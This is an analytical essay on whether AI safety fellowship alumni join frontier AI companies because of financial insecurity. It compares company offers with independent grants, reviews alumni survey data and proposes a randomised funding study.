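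A permanent job offers less security in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff without notice. Even there, a nonprofit's employee is usually more secure than a researcher on a personal grant. Someone else applies for the next grant while the employee does research, and the organisation may have reserves or several donors to keep it running if funding is delayed.

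## Weighing an offer from a frontier company

A safety job at a frontier company pays far more than a typical research grant and gives researchers access to models that outsiders can't use. It also gives them a financial stake in the company whose risks they study. A fellow who gets an offer has to decide what it is worth, what they would give up, and whether they would still want the job if they could afford to turn it down.

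### What the offer contains

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed a salary of $350,000–500,000 in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listed £250,000–270,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* offers $250,000–445,000 to study whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) gives a lower range of $174,000–253,000 in California. The San Francisco and DeepMind jobs also come with equity.

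For these jobs, Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering. It also wants some experience of empirical AI research, which a fellowship provides, but doesn't require a PhD.

The benefits are worth a lot to someone who would otherwise pay for their own. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) lists medical, dental and vision insurance for the employee's family, and bonuses for some staff. Taro's copy of an Anthropic vacancy from January 2025, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, lists 22 weeks of paid parental leave in the United States and pension contributions matching 4% of salary. On a salary of $350,000, that match would be $14,000, more than twice the pension saving in the Berkeley budget.

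Anthropic sponsors visas and has an immigration lawyer to help, but it can't sponsor every role or candidate. Unlike METR and ARC, a company generally has to compete for a limited number of new H-1B visas each year, so a foreign fellow should ask when they could legally start.

The offer also includes access that a grant can't buy. The OpenAI researcher would study how each stage of training affects a model's reasoning, and might test monitoring methods on the company's largest training runs. They would also work near the people who trained the model, who can explain an odd result.

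### A company year and a grant year

The table compares one year on the Berkeley grant with one year on Anthropic's lowest San Francisco salary. The last column adds $200,000 of equity, an assumption based on a commenter's estimate that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 in late 2025. The commenter was replying to Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

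| | Grant | Company, salary only | Company, with equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | $102,700 | $350,000 | $550,000 |
| Tax | $25,600 | $137,000 | $235,000 |
| Health insurance and workspace | $11,000 | Company pays | Company pays |
| Rent and living costs | $46,600 | $46,600 | $46,600 |
| **Left to save** | **$19,500** | **$166,400** | **$268,400** |

The taxes on company pay are rough estimates based on 2026 rates for a single Californian. Even without equity, an employee who kept living like a grantee could save more than eight times as much as a grantee. At the Berkeley researcher's basic spending of $54,000 a year, one year's savings would pay for about three years of independent research without equity and almost five with it, which is more time than most funders would give a newcomer.

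The grant column assumes a full year of funding. A researcher funded only 70% of the time, as in the slower twelve-month example earlier, would average about $72,000 a year before tax.

The equity column is the least certain. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Equity worth $200,000 at the opening price would have fallen to about $158,000. Employees also must stay until their equity vests (becomes theirs), and existing holders can sell many of their shares only in stages over the coming year.

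News stories about rich employees are a poor guide to what a new offer is worth. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, reports a combined $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each, but that average includes people who joined when the company was worth much less.

The comparison also leaves out the work itself. A grantee can spend six months on a question that interests nobody else, while an employee has to fit in with a team. The comparison also ignores the chance of getting an offer, which may be small for someone just out of a fellowship, and it leaves out employers other than the frontier companies. METR's engineering salaries start above the bottom of OpenAI's range, so a fellow with an offer from METR could stay outside the frontier companies without giving up much salary. But most fellows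 don't have that choice, and even DeepMind's lowest figure is twice $85,000, the salary roughly equivalent to the Berkeley grant.

### Fellowships run by companies

Some fellows reach the companies through another fellowship. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000 in total, for its May and July 2026 cohorts. This was about three times MATS's weekly rate, though MATS also provides housing and meals. In Anthropic's program, mentors propose projects, and each fellow chooses one to develop with its mentor, usually aiming to publish a paper.

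The programme works like a long job trial. Applicants go through reference checks, technical tests and interviews. Anthropic's researchers then spend four months seeing how the successful ones choose experiments, write code and respond when something fails. The hiring managers interviewed by MATS valued this kind of evidence most. Fellows can also find out whether they like Anthropic's research questions and colleagues. They learn less about an employee's daily work because they mainly use outside tools.

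Anthropic told fellowship applicants that it didn't guarantee a job, but that strong performance might show a fellow would fit in. At the time, over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer. According to the current programme page on the Anthropic alignment blog, there have been more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety. The figures are compatible because some people turn down offers and the later figure covers more cohorts.

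The stipend and about $60,000 of compute together cost Anthropic roughly $127,000 per fellow. If 35% join, that is about $360,000 per hire, roughly a year's salary, not counting mentors' time. Anthropic also gets research from fellows it doesn't hire, and over 65% of all fellows have published work from the programme.

The hiring rate doesn't show that Anthropic draws fellows away from independent research. Anthropic advertised for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so many of them probably wanted a company job before they applied. For these people the fellowship is a route to that job, and more independent grants might have made no difference.

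Fellows should check which track they are joining. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. Reinforcement learning can make models safer, but companies also use it to make them more capable. Anthropic's earlier advertisement required fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and offered no visa sponsorship. A MATS fellow whose American exchange visa is ending may therefore be eligible for sponsorship as an Anthropic employee but not as a fellow.

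OpenAI's programme is newer. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes it as a pilot for external researchers. OpenAI provides compute, a monthly stipend, a mentor and a desk in Berkeley, and expects a substantial result such as a paper or dataset. The only cohort so far is still at work, so there is no record of how many fellows later join the company.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a wider trend of AI developers funding outside researchers, and also mentions Google and DeepMind. An alignment fellow may have a more direct connection to DeepMind through MATS, where some DeepMind researchers are mentors. The hypothetical fellow has just finished MATS, so a second fellowship would make most sense if it introduced them to a team they hadn't worked with.

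### Questions to ask before accepting

A job title doesn't always reveal whether a role is about safety or capabilities. The team hiring for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role publishes research and puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI sells. One of its aims is to make models follow instructions more reliably, which could prevent dangerous mistakes and also makes a better product. The fellow should ask what they would work on in the first six months, who would use the results, and whether their manager's success depends on safety or on releasing a model.

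They should also ask what happens if priorities change. The Next Web cites a *New Yorker* investigation which reported that OpenAI had dissolved its AGI-readiness team and its superalignment team, which was set up to control AI far smarter than people. A researcher who joins for one project could be moved to another after they have come to rely on the salary. The most useful people to ask are former members of the team, who can say where they went and whether anyone refused a transfer and stayed at the company. Anthropic lets applicants choose which teams to be considered for, so a fellow can at least avoid applying to a capabilities team by accident.

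Permission to publish varies between jobs and may be negotiable. OpenAI wants its monitoring researcher to produce publishable work when the results advance alignment science, but someone has to judge which results qualify. Carlsmith spent a good deal of time settling his publishing terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish writing about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He was already a well-known writer, so a new fellowship graduate may have less power to negotiate the same terms.

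Confidentiality can limit what researchers do after they leave a company. OpenAI's alignment researchers, for example, have to protect the company's non-public information. Someone who spends two years improving a secret monitoring method may have to start again on a different problem as an independent researcher, and may have few papers to show a funder even if their work was excellent.

Some contracts also limit what people can say. Carlsmith mentions secret non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise a company) among the past controversies about Anthropic. The fellow should ask for every document they would have to sign, including any the company might ask them to sign when they leave, and show them all to a lawyer before resigning from another job or moving house.

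### How equity affects judgement and leaving

Equity gives employees a reason to want their company to succeed commercially. Suppose a safety researcher holds $400,000 of shares and must advise whether to delay a model. If the delay would cut the share price by 10%, honest advice to delay could cost them $40,000. Even if they aren't thinking about the money, it could make the evidence for releasing the model look a little stronger to them.

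Commenters on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* disagreed about how much equity affects an employee's judgement. One Anthropic employee had considered giving up their equity and decided against it. They thought their social circle, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know were among the far stronger pressures on their judgement. They had never noticed the equity influencing them when they argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. Someone fairly objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. Another commenter thought equity could help, since colleagues may listen more to a warning from someone who also stands to lose money.

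Carlsmith decided to accept his equity for now. He wrote that the sum was "enough that I don't turn it down casually", partly because he could donate it and because it would give him security, freedom to change careers and money for his own projects or family. He acknowledged that the conflict of interest was real and said he might give up the shares later. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave.

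Most fellows could copy this last precaution. An employee who saves $166,400 a year can resign and work independently for three years. An employee who takes on a large mortgage and saves nothing earns more than the grantee but may find it just as hard to go a month without pay.

Equity can keep people in a job while they wait for it to vest, then make it easier for them to leave once they can sell. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the second possibility on the day the shares began trading. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples of people who left OpenAI and went on to work in government or independently: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both are successes picked by a charity that advises company employees on their next step,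 so they show that leaving can work but not how often it does.

Employees can also give equity away. According to one of the Anthropic employees in the discussion, people who joined later could have the company match donations of up to 25% of their equity. Someone with $200,000 of equity could give $50,000, and the match would bring the donation to $100,000. If it went to a charity that funds independent researchers, it would provide close to a year's grant on the Berkeley budget.

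### Whether safety-minded people should accept

Carlsmith's essay is frank about the case against his decision to join Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger of AI systems seeking power, and his new job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He believes that companies like Anthropic are building technology with at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone.

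The most basic objection to joining is that the company does more harm than good by speeding up the race to build dangerous AI. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, because a frontier company can do alignment research on the strongest models, set better standards for its industry and provide credible evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision depended on it, since one person can do enough good inside a harmful organisation to justify working there. That argument is more convincing for a researcher who uncovers deception in a new model than for one who mostly makes the model easier to sell.

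People who want to slow or halt AI development also object that outsiders are better placed to campaign for limits, because companies will resist being slowed down. Carlsmith supports coordinated limits on developing superintelligence, but he thinks someone still has to learn how to make advanced AI safe, since this is much of what a pause would be for. He also thinks insiders can help bring limits about by sharing evidence of danger.

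Carlsmith was less able to answer the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. If they all work in one place, they may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer, and one company's mistakes could affect much of the field. He accepted that he was adding to the problem. He also worried that working there would change his views, but took some comfort in having published them first. Someone three months into the field lacks that protection and may form most of their opinions about AI risk among people who work at the company.

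Harsher critics think safety-minded people should refuse these jobs altogether. They argue that companies neglect the hardest problems and choose safety research that helps them keep building more capable models. Training models on human feedback, for example, helped control their behaviour but also turned them into popular products. The critics doubt that a junior employee could change a company's direction, or would even see the most worrying evidence. They also think anyone good enough for a frontier company to hire could do good research elsewhere.

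Some reply that companies need alignment researchers on their staff to put good ideas into practice. If everyone who takes the risks seriously stays away, the people training the most powerful models will be those who worry least. Critics answer that ordinary engineers could apply a reliable alignment method if one were published, and that no company yet has such a method for AI much smarter than people.

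A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the companies have a 30% chance of solving alignment, outside researchers have a 50% chance, and either success would be enough. If the chances are independent, there is a 35% chance that both groups fail. An employee who raises the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points lowers the risk of failure by 0.005 points. But they may also help the company build capable models sooner, which leaves outsiders less time. If this cuts the outsiders' chance by more than about 0.007 points, the employee has increased the overall risk of failure.

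Nobody can measure effects this small, so a person's answer depends mostly on whether they think the companies' methods could work at all and how much their own job would speed up capabilities. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that strengthening a company might itself be good if that company would handle powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals, but that not every company can be more responsible than its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* takes a middle position, arguing that some jobs at these companies may be among the best available for reducing risk.

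The critics' claim that good candidates could work elsewhere is weakest for newcomers. Supervisors are scarce outside the companies, so an able newcomer may find no one to employ them, and a grant would provide income but not a senior colleague. The claim is much stronger for an experienced engineer with offers from both METR and Anthropic.

### Accepting for impact or for security

Carlsmith already had a full-time job at one of the largest funders of AI safety, and he joined Anthropic because he thought it might be where he could do the most good. His move therefore isn't evidence that financial precarity drives researchers to frontier companies, though he did value financial security when he decided to keep his equity.

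Persuasion may also have led some people to join companies. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that ethically motivated people who might have put up with low academic pay and insecurity had been given "a green light to go for the companies", and that this weakened academia as an independent critic. This is one person's opinion about a whole field, but if it's right, these people chose companies because of advice about where they would do the most good, and longer grants wouldn't change that.

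The hypothetical fellow is in a different position from Carlsmith. Suppose the company makes its offer in early January and wants an answer within two weeks, before Lightcone has decided on the fellow's grant. The fellow's savings will run out before any Lightcone money could arrive. If the fellow would rather stay independent but accepts the offer to avoid the risk of missing February's rent, they are taking the job for financial security. They might have stayed independent with a promise of $3,000 to cover the month and an earlier decision from Lightcone.

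If a funder guarantees a researcher $102,700 a year for two years and they still choose the company, insecurity is no longer the main reason. They may want the larger salary, access to unreleased models or the colleagues, or they may agree with Carlsmith about impact. Higher pay and security are easy to confuse because the company's salary provides both, but a funder could offer two secure years without paying close to $350,000.

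A fellow can have all these motives at once and be wrong about which one decided their choice. Someone with three weeks of money left has a strong incentive to find the arguments for joining convincing. Fellows would learn more about their own reasons by writing down, before any offer arrives, which jobs they would refuse if they had a year's expenses saved.

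## Testing whether precarity sends alumni to the companies

Funders need to know why alumni in general take company jobs. The claim about precarity is that financial insecurity pushes alumni into jobs they would otherwise refuse, and that what a fellowship teaches has little effect on their choice. Either part could be true without the other. For example, longer grants might keep some alumni independent even if a persuasive mentor led others to join Anthropic.

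### What should happen if the claim is right

If lack of money pushes alumni into the companies, more of them should join when grants are hard to get. The supply of grants has changed abruptly several times, most recently when the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing it. Someone could test this prediction by matching Manifund's grants database with researchers' job histories, which are often public, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

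Any such match would be hard to interpret because company hiring has changed too. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year while the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. If each began with 20 researchers, Anthropic would add 40 in a year and FAR.AI 20, so two-thirds of the new jobs would be at Anthropic. More alumni would probably join companies even if grants were as easy to get as before.

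The two-month pause in EA Funds' payments in 2025 would make a cleaner test, because it was unrelated to company hiring. But the LTFF made only about 20 grants a month in 2022–23, and many went to people who weren't alignment researchers, so a study of the pause might have only ten or twenty people to follow.

If precarity sends alumni to the companies, applicants who narrowly miss a grant should also join them more often than those who narrowly win one. The two groups would be alike in most ways except the money, so this is a much better test than comparing all winners with all losers. Funders know whom they rejected, but they haven't published what those people did next.

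MATS could run a version of this test on its extension, where reviewers score work blind. The obstacle is numbers. In a cohort of 120, about 112 people would apply and MATS would turn down about 22. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, by the usual statistical standard, a study needs roughly this many people in each:

7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

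*p* and *q* are the shares of each group who join a company. If 30% of rejected applicants and 15% of accepted ones joined, the study would need 118 people per group. MATS would take six cohorts, or two years, to reject that many, and most of them wouldn't be near misses.

MATS has more data on admission to the fellowship itself. According to MATS (2026), the roughly 600 top-scoring applicants for summer 2026 reached the last stage, and 63 of those who got no offer went on a waiting list. A near-miss comparison at the 600 cut-off would be useless, because mentors almost never chose anyone who had only just cleared it. It would be better to compare the waiting list with the last people to get offers. Application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so luck probably decided many of the close cases.

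That comparison would measure the effect of doing a fellowship, though, not of having money after one. MATS also knows little about the people it rejects. In the summer 2026 round, 569 applicants said they had applied before, but according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, the form had no question about when. Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. If so, they had no company job to go to, but Kidd was arguing for the value of MATS at the time and gave no figures.

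MATS asked the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done if they hadn't been admitted. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21% chose working at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment. All of them had been admitted, so these guesses were never tested.

If precarity sends alumni to the companies, those with savings should move there less often, because they can afford to wait for the next grant. None of the published alumni surveys reports savings. The closest proxy is in MATS's 2024 survey, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS could check whether these alumni were less likely to take company jobs later, but willingness to work unpaid may reflect enthusiasm as much as savings.

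Even good data on savings could be misleading, because someone who spent five years as a software engineer is likely to have both savings and the skills that companies want. People with savings might therefore join companies more often, even if a lack of money pushes others to join. A fair comparison would include only fellows who already had a company offer, and measure whether those with a longer runway were more likely to decline it.

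Finally, if precarity sends alumni to the companies, programmes that teach different things should lose similar shares of their alumni to them. The best data for testing this come from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, in which Christopher Clay collected profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Clay offers the data to researchers on request and lists which fellowships send alumni to which companies as an open question.

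Similar rates across programmes wouldn't show that precarity sends alumni to the companies, since the same salaries could attract alumni of every programme. Different rates wouldn't refute the claim either, because GovAI's fellows mostly study policy and Tarbell's are journalists, and frontier companies make them different offers. Some programmes are also too small to give a reliable rate. Clay's data include 31 people from PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. If the underlying rate were 4.5%, we would expect one or two of them to have joined companies, but there would be about a one in four chance of seeing none.

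### Where alumni have gone

MATS's 2024 survey went to everyone who had finished one of its first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships on alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%. Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

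MATS first reported 7%, based on five people, and later corrected the figure. Two of the five hadn't finished a programme in the period the survey covered. Of the other three, two were on pretraining teams at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third was in a start-up incubator working on businesses meant to improve AI safety. Two of these three had replied too late for the main figures. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because other alumni had also replied late.

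The roughly 85 people who didn't reply matter more than this correction, because someone who now trains larger models may be less keen to answer an alignment programme's survey. If a tenth of those who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the figure for all alumni would be about 6%.

The survey counts against a strong version of the claim. Many of these alumni left MATS after FTX's collapse, when the LTFF was short of money, yet about 21 of the 72 were doing independent research in 2024. But the survey can't show how many had gone to the companies, because safety staff there generally chose the same "alignment/control" category as staff at nonprofits. MATS told a reader that it was researching each person's employer separately.

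Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the 647 people from all nine programmes, or about 30, worked at frontier companies outside explicit safety teams. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and described these quick figures as directional. They leave out company safety staff, who are central to the claim. Some of the 647 were also still on a fellowship and hadn't yet had a chance to leave for a company.

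More of Clay's alumni, 11.1%, went on to another fellowship. The rate was 20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS, which Clay takes as a sign that ERA suits people at an earlier stage. Some may have needed a second stipend because they couldn't find a job, in which case they were in a precarious position but didn't move to a company. Others may just have needed six months' training.

A comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives a higher figure for capabilities work. The commenter, who called MATS's graduates "our alumni", said that MATS's long-term career data showed eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities, which would mean that 11% of those in either kind of role work on capabilities. The figure may be higher because alumni have moved towards capabilities since 2024, or because this count includes people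 who didn't answer the survey or uses a wider definition of capabilities work.

| Source | Who it covers | Company or capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni who chose to reply | 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS survey with two late replies | 74 alumni | 4.1% in capabilities |
| Clay | 647 people from nine fellowships | About 4.5% at frontier companies outside safety teams |
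| Comment on MATS career data, 2026 | Number of people not given | 11% of those in safety or capabilities roles |

None of these sources gives the share of alumni who work at frontier companies in any role. The MATS figure of 80% is for alumni working anywhere in AI safety or security. It also covers only people who graduated before 2025, which leaves out those who have had the least time to find a job.

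### Whether later cohorts got less money

An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey gives the share of each cohort that reported receiving funding after MATS. These figures seem at first to show that grants became scarce.

| Cohort | Finished after the main programme | Went on to an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 4, summer 2023 | 90% of 10 people | No figure |
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 83% of 6 | 100% of 4 |
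| 6, summer 2024 | 45% of 11 | 83% of 12 |
| 7, winter 2024–25 | 30% of 10 | 30% of 20 |
| 8, summer 2025 | 20% of 15 | 22% of 18 |

Across cohorts 4 to 6, 77% of respondents had received funding, compared with 25% across cohorts 7 and 8. Part of this drop must come from timing. MATS sent the survey between July and September 2025, when summer 2023 fellows had had two years to win a grant and summer 2025 fellows had barely finished, if at all. The analysis also counted blank answers as "no".

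The extension's rules also affected the figures. All four respondents from the spring 2024 extension reported funding, which was then required for admission. Now that MATS pays for extensions, newer fellows have less reason to apply for outside grants. The number of people with grants could therefore fall even as fellows became more secure.

Applicants also changed between cohorts. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rise from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10, and the share of applicants with doctorates drops from 28% to 8% between cohorts 9 and 10. Some of that drop may come from missing answers, since the education figures for cohort 10 add up to only 75%. But comparing how often each cohort joined companies would still mean comparing different sorts of people.

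The 2025 analysis also has a column headed "frontier lab", with figures between 50% and 100%, but the accompanying text doesn't define the column clearly enough to settle what it measures. It would be a mistake to read the figures as the shares employed by frontier companies. For the latest group, the column shows 100%, next to 94% at AI safety organisations, so on that reading nearly everyone would be in both categories.

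### What fellows wanted before they left

Other explanations for why alumni join companies are easier to tell apart when we ask which alumni would join and what they would do if a funder guaranteed them two years' pay.

| Reason for joining | Who would join most often | Effect of guaranteed pay |
|---|---|---|
| Precarity | People with little money and no other offer | Many would stay out |
| An earlier wish to work there | People who wanted a company job when they applied | Small |
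| Mentors | Fellows whose mentors work at companies | Small |
| Suitable skills | Good engineers doing empirical research | Small |
| Belief in greater impact | People who think their work needs inside access | Small |

The best evidence on what fellows wanted comes from the two surveys of the 2024 extension, which let MATS compare plans with outcomes. MATS reports that most fellows had aimed for a frontier company. Several of these fellows tried to join one, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding.

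At the follow-up, about six of the 18 respondents were doing independent research and four were in PhD programmes. One had taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier company. At least one of the three without paid work had wanted to work for a frontier company.

In this group, a lack of jobs often kept alumni in independent research, which is the opposite of the claim that precarity sends them to companies. Some were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, and would presumably have left sooner if a company had hired them. The one person who took a technical job outside safety might fit the claim, but MATS doesn't explain that choice.

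Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, and companies have hired many more safety researchers since 2024. Fellows may also have stated their plans too late to show what they originally wanted. By the end of an extension, months of worrying about grants might have led someone to try for a company job. Asking fellows about their plans before the fellowship begins would avoid this problem.

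Individual answers to the 2024 alumni survey show both motives. One person called short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". They had also applied for years to every safety job that fit their constraints and were beginning to doubt that they would have much impact. Nothing in the answer suggests that a frontier company was an option.

Another was about to pause a PhD and join Anthropic's safety researchers. They wanted to contribute directly to alignment, influence safety policy, get experience of frontier research, and build up "career capital, savings, etc." Money was one of their reasons, but they also gave almost every other reason in the table. A longer grant might not have kept someone who was already leaving a PhD.

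### Mentors and skills

Many MATS mentors work at frontier companies and could lead fellows to jobs there regardless of the fellows' savings. Alumni in the 2024 survey benefited most from mentors with more experience and time, several of whom were safety researchers at large AI companies. Fellows on that year's extension visited DeepMind's London offices, where they could discuss their projects with staff and pitch them.

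A mentor can lead someone to a nonprofit just as easily. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood Research, enjoyed it so much that he took time off from his studies, and still works there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker, reports him saying that the chance to intern at Redwood was necessary for getting the job. The essay's cases aren't a random sample, since the grantmaker chose people doing work she thought important.

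Comparing fellows with company mentors to fellows with nonprofit mentors wouldn't settle the question, because fellows choose which mentors to apply to, and someone who hopes to work at Anthropic will prefer a mentor from there. It would be better to compare people who applied to both kinds of mentor but were accepted by only one. MATS has the rankings needed to find them, though each cohort might contain few such people.

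Skills are another possible cause. For the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS based 50% of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. Half of the technical part was for machine learning engineering and 30% for software engineering, so engineering made up 28% of the whole score and mathematics 7%. MATS was therefore partly selecting people who already had skills that companies pay for before the program began.

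Kidd says experimenters fill most jobs in the field, and that people who turn theoretical arguments into new kinds of experiment rarely get hired because the good ones tend to run organisations already. If most alumni who join the companies do so because they have suitable skills, the companies should hire far more people from empirical programmes than from theoretical ones.

Theorists would make a useful comparison because they can run out of grant money as easily as anyone else. If precarity pushes people out of independent research regardless of their skills, theorists should leave as often as empirical researchers, but go to universities or ordinary software jobs. A study that counted only moves to frontier companies would miss these departures. MATS has separate theory and empirical tracks, so it could make this comparison within one programme, but it hasn't published outcomes by track.

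Theorists also need much less compute. If they left as often as empirical researchers with equally short grants, lack of compute would probably not be an important cause. If only the empirical researchers left, compute and engineering skill could both explain the difference.

Skills can't fully explain why alumni join companies, because many fellows lack the skills companies want. In the 2024 extension, most of those surveyed worried about whether they were technically ready, and some mentioned that leading companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

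### What fellowships teach

Fellowships mostly don't seem to discourage fellows from joining the companies, although the claim that alumni join whatever their fellowship taught them assumes that they do. MATS supports many different views of how research might reduce AI risk, and Kidd compares it to an index fund. It doesn't tell fellows that good alignment research has to happen outside the companies, so a graduate who joins Anthropic isn't necessarily going against what MATS taught.

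*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) examines what fellows are asked to work on. Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes, such as interpretability. Garg had spent several months applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and came to see a fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu".

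A list of projects shows which technical skills a fellow might learn, but little of the career advice they hear informally. Two fellows could both study interpretability, one with a mentor who thinks outsiders should check the companies' work and the other with a mentor who works for one of those companies. Anyone comparing curricula would need to record mentors' views as well as research topics.

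Much of what fellows learn comes from the people around them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same about other fellows. One respondent thought the greatest benefit was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. If those researchers see company work as the best way to reduce risk, fellows may absorb that view too, and the fellowship's teaching would then be a cause of their moving to a company.

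A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought programmes could do serious harm if they mainly send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and distinguished these from programmes that help people understand what is happening. On this view, changing what a fellowship does could matter a great deal, even if grants stayed short.

### Belief in impact

Some alumni join a company because they think they can do the most good there. In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed a broader group, 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks, and asked each for the four most important influences on their career. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's work received 11%, Open Philanthropy 4% and FTX's charitable fund 2%.

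Survey respondents named communities and ideas far more often than funders, which fits the view that beliefs matter more than grants. But the survey asked what had shaped their careers as a whole, and someone who entered AI safety because of a book can still choose an employer to cover the rent. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the organisations respondents named, and found some respondents through those organisations.

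Money clearly mattered in one case from the grantmaker's essay. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, began doing safety research with an LTFF grant in 2022. He had already wanted to do it but worried about whether it was financially responsible and what would happen to his career. Once he had the grant, those worries no longer seemed important, and he was encouraged that someone had bet money on him.

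Hobbhahn's account supports part of the claim, because a small grant helped him act on a belief he already held. It doesn't show that he would otherwise have joined a frontier company, since he was doing a PhD at the time and might have finished it instead.

After university, Neel Nanda nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided he was being too cautious and spent a year on AI safety internships instead. Anthropic then offered him a job, and he found that interpretability suited him. He now works at Google DeepMind. His secure option was in finance, and he reached a frontier company only after taking a risk.

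### A study that would decide the matter

The most convincing test would give some alumni secure funding at random. A group of funders could invite people finishing technical fellowships to apply for two years of guaranteed pay, set aside the clearly strong and clearly weak applications, and hold a lottery among the rest. Winners and losers would have similar prospects on average, so if the winners joined frontier companies less often, the guarantee would be the reason.

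Before the fellowship, each person would state which jobs they wanted and how much they had saved. Just before the lottery, they would answer again and also report their job offers and their mentor's employer. The researchers running the study would then follow everyone, including people who left the field, and record safety and capabilities jobs separately. The follow-up would need to last at least a year after the money ended, because a two-year grant might only postpone a move to a company.

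The guarantee should pay about what a normal grant does, to separate the effect of security from that of high pay. At the MATS extension's $7,680 a month, two years would cost about $184,000 per person.

Suppose 30% of alumni without secure funding would join a frontier company, and the guarantee would halve this to 15%. By the earlier formula, the test requires 118 people per group. But lottery losers can still apply elsewhere. If 40% of them find equally secure funding, 24% of the losers will join companies, compared with 15% of the winners. Detecting this smaller difference requires 300 people per group, or 600 in all.

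MATS couldn't supply that many in a year, but the whole field probably could, since Zurek expected at least 2,000 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026. Guaranteed pay for 300 winners would cost at most $55 million over two years. That is a lot for a study, although it would also pay for up to 600 person-years of research. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's training and recruitment team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

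The same lottery could be used to test the role of compute. Half of the winners and half of the losers, again chosen at random, would get a $20,000 compute budget. The researchers could then see whether compute kept people from joining the companies, both when they had secure pay and when they didn't. The effect of scarce posts would be harder to test, because posts need good supervisors and a funder can't create those by lottery.

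To test the part of the claim about teaching, fellowships would have to vary what they teach. They could randomly offer half of each cohort a few seminars on research careers outside the companies, with speakers who had stayed independent or turned down an offer. If the fellows offered the seminars later joined companies less often than the others, that would show that teaching matters, even if secure pay matters more. But a few seminars are much less teaching than a whole fellowship, so finding no effect from them wouldn't prove that a fellowship has none.

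Capabilities jobs would be the hardest outcome to study because so few alumni seem to take them. If the true rate were 4.5%, Clay's estimate for company jobs outside safety teams, a study would need about 1,000 people per group to detect a drop to half that rate. The study might have to combine several years of fellows.

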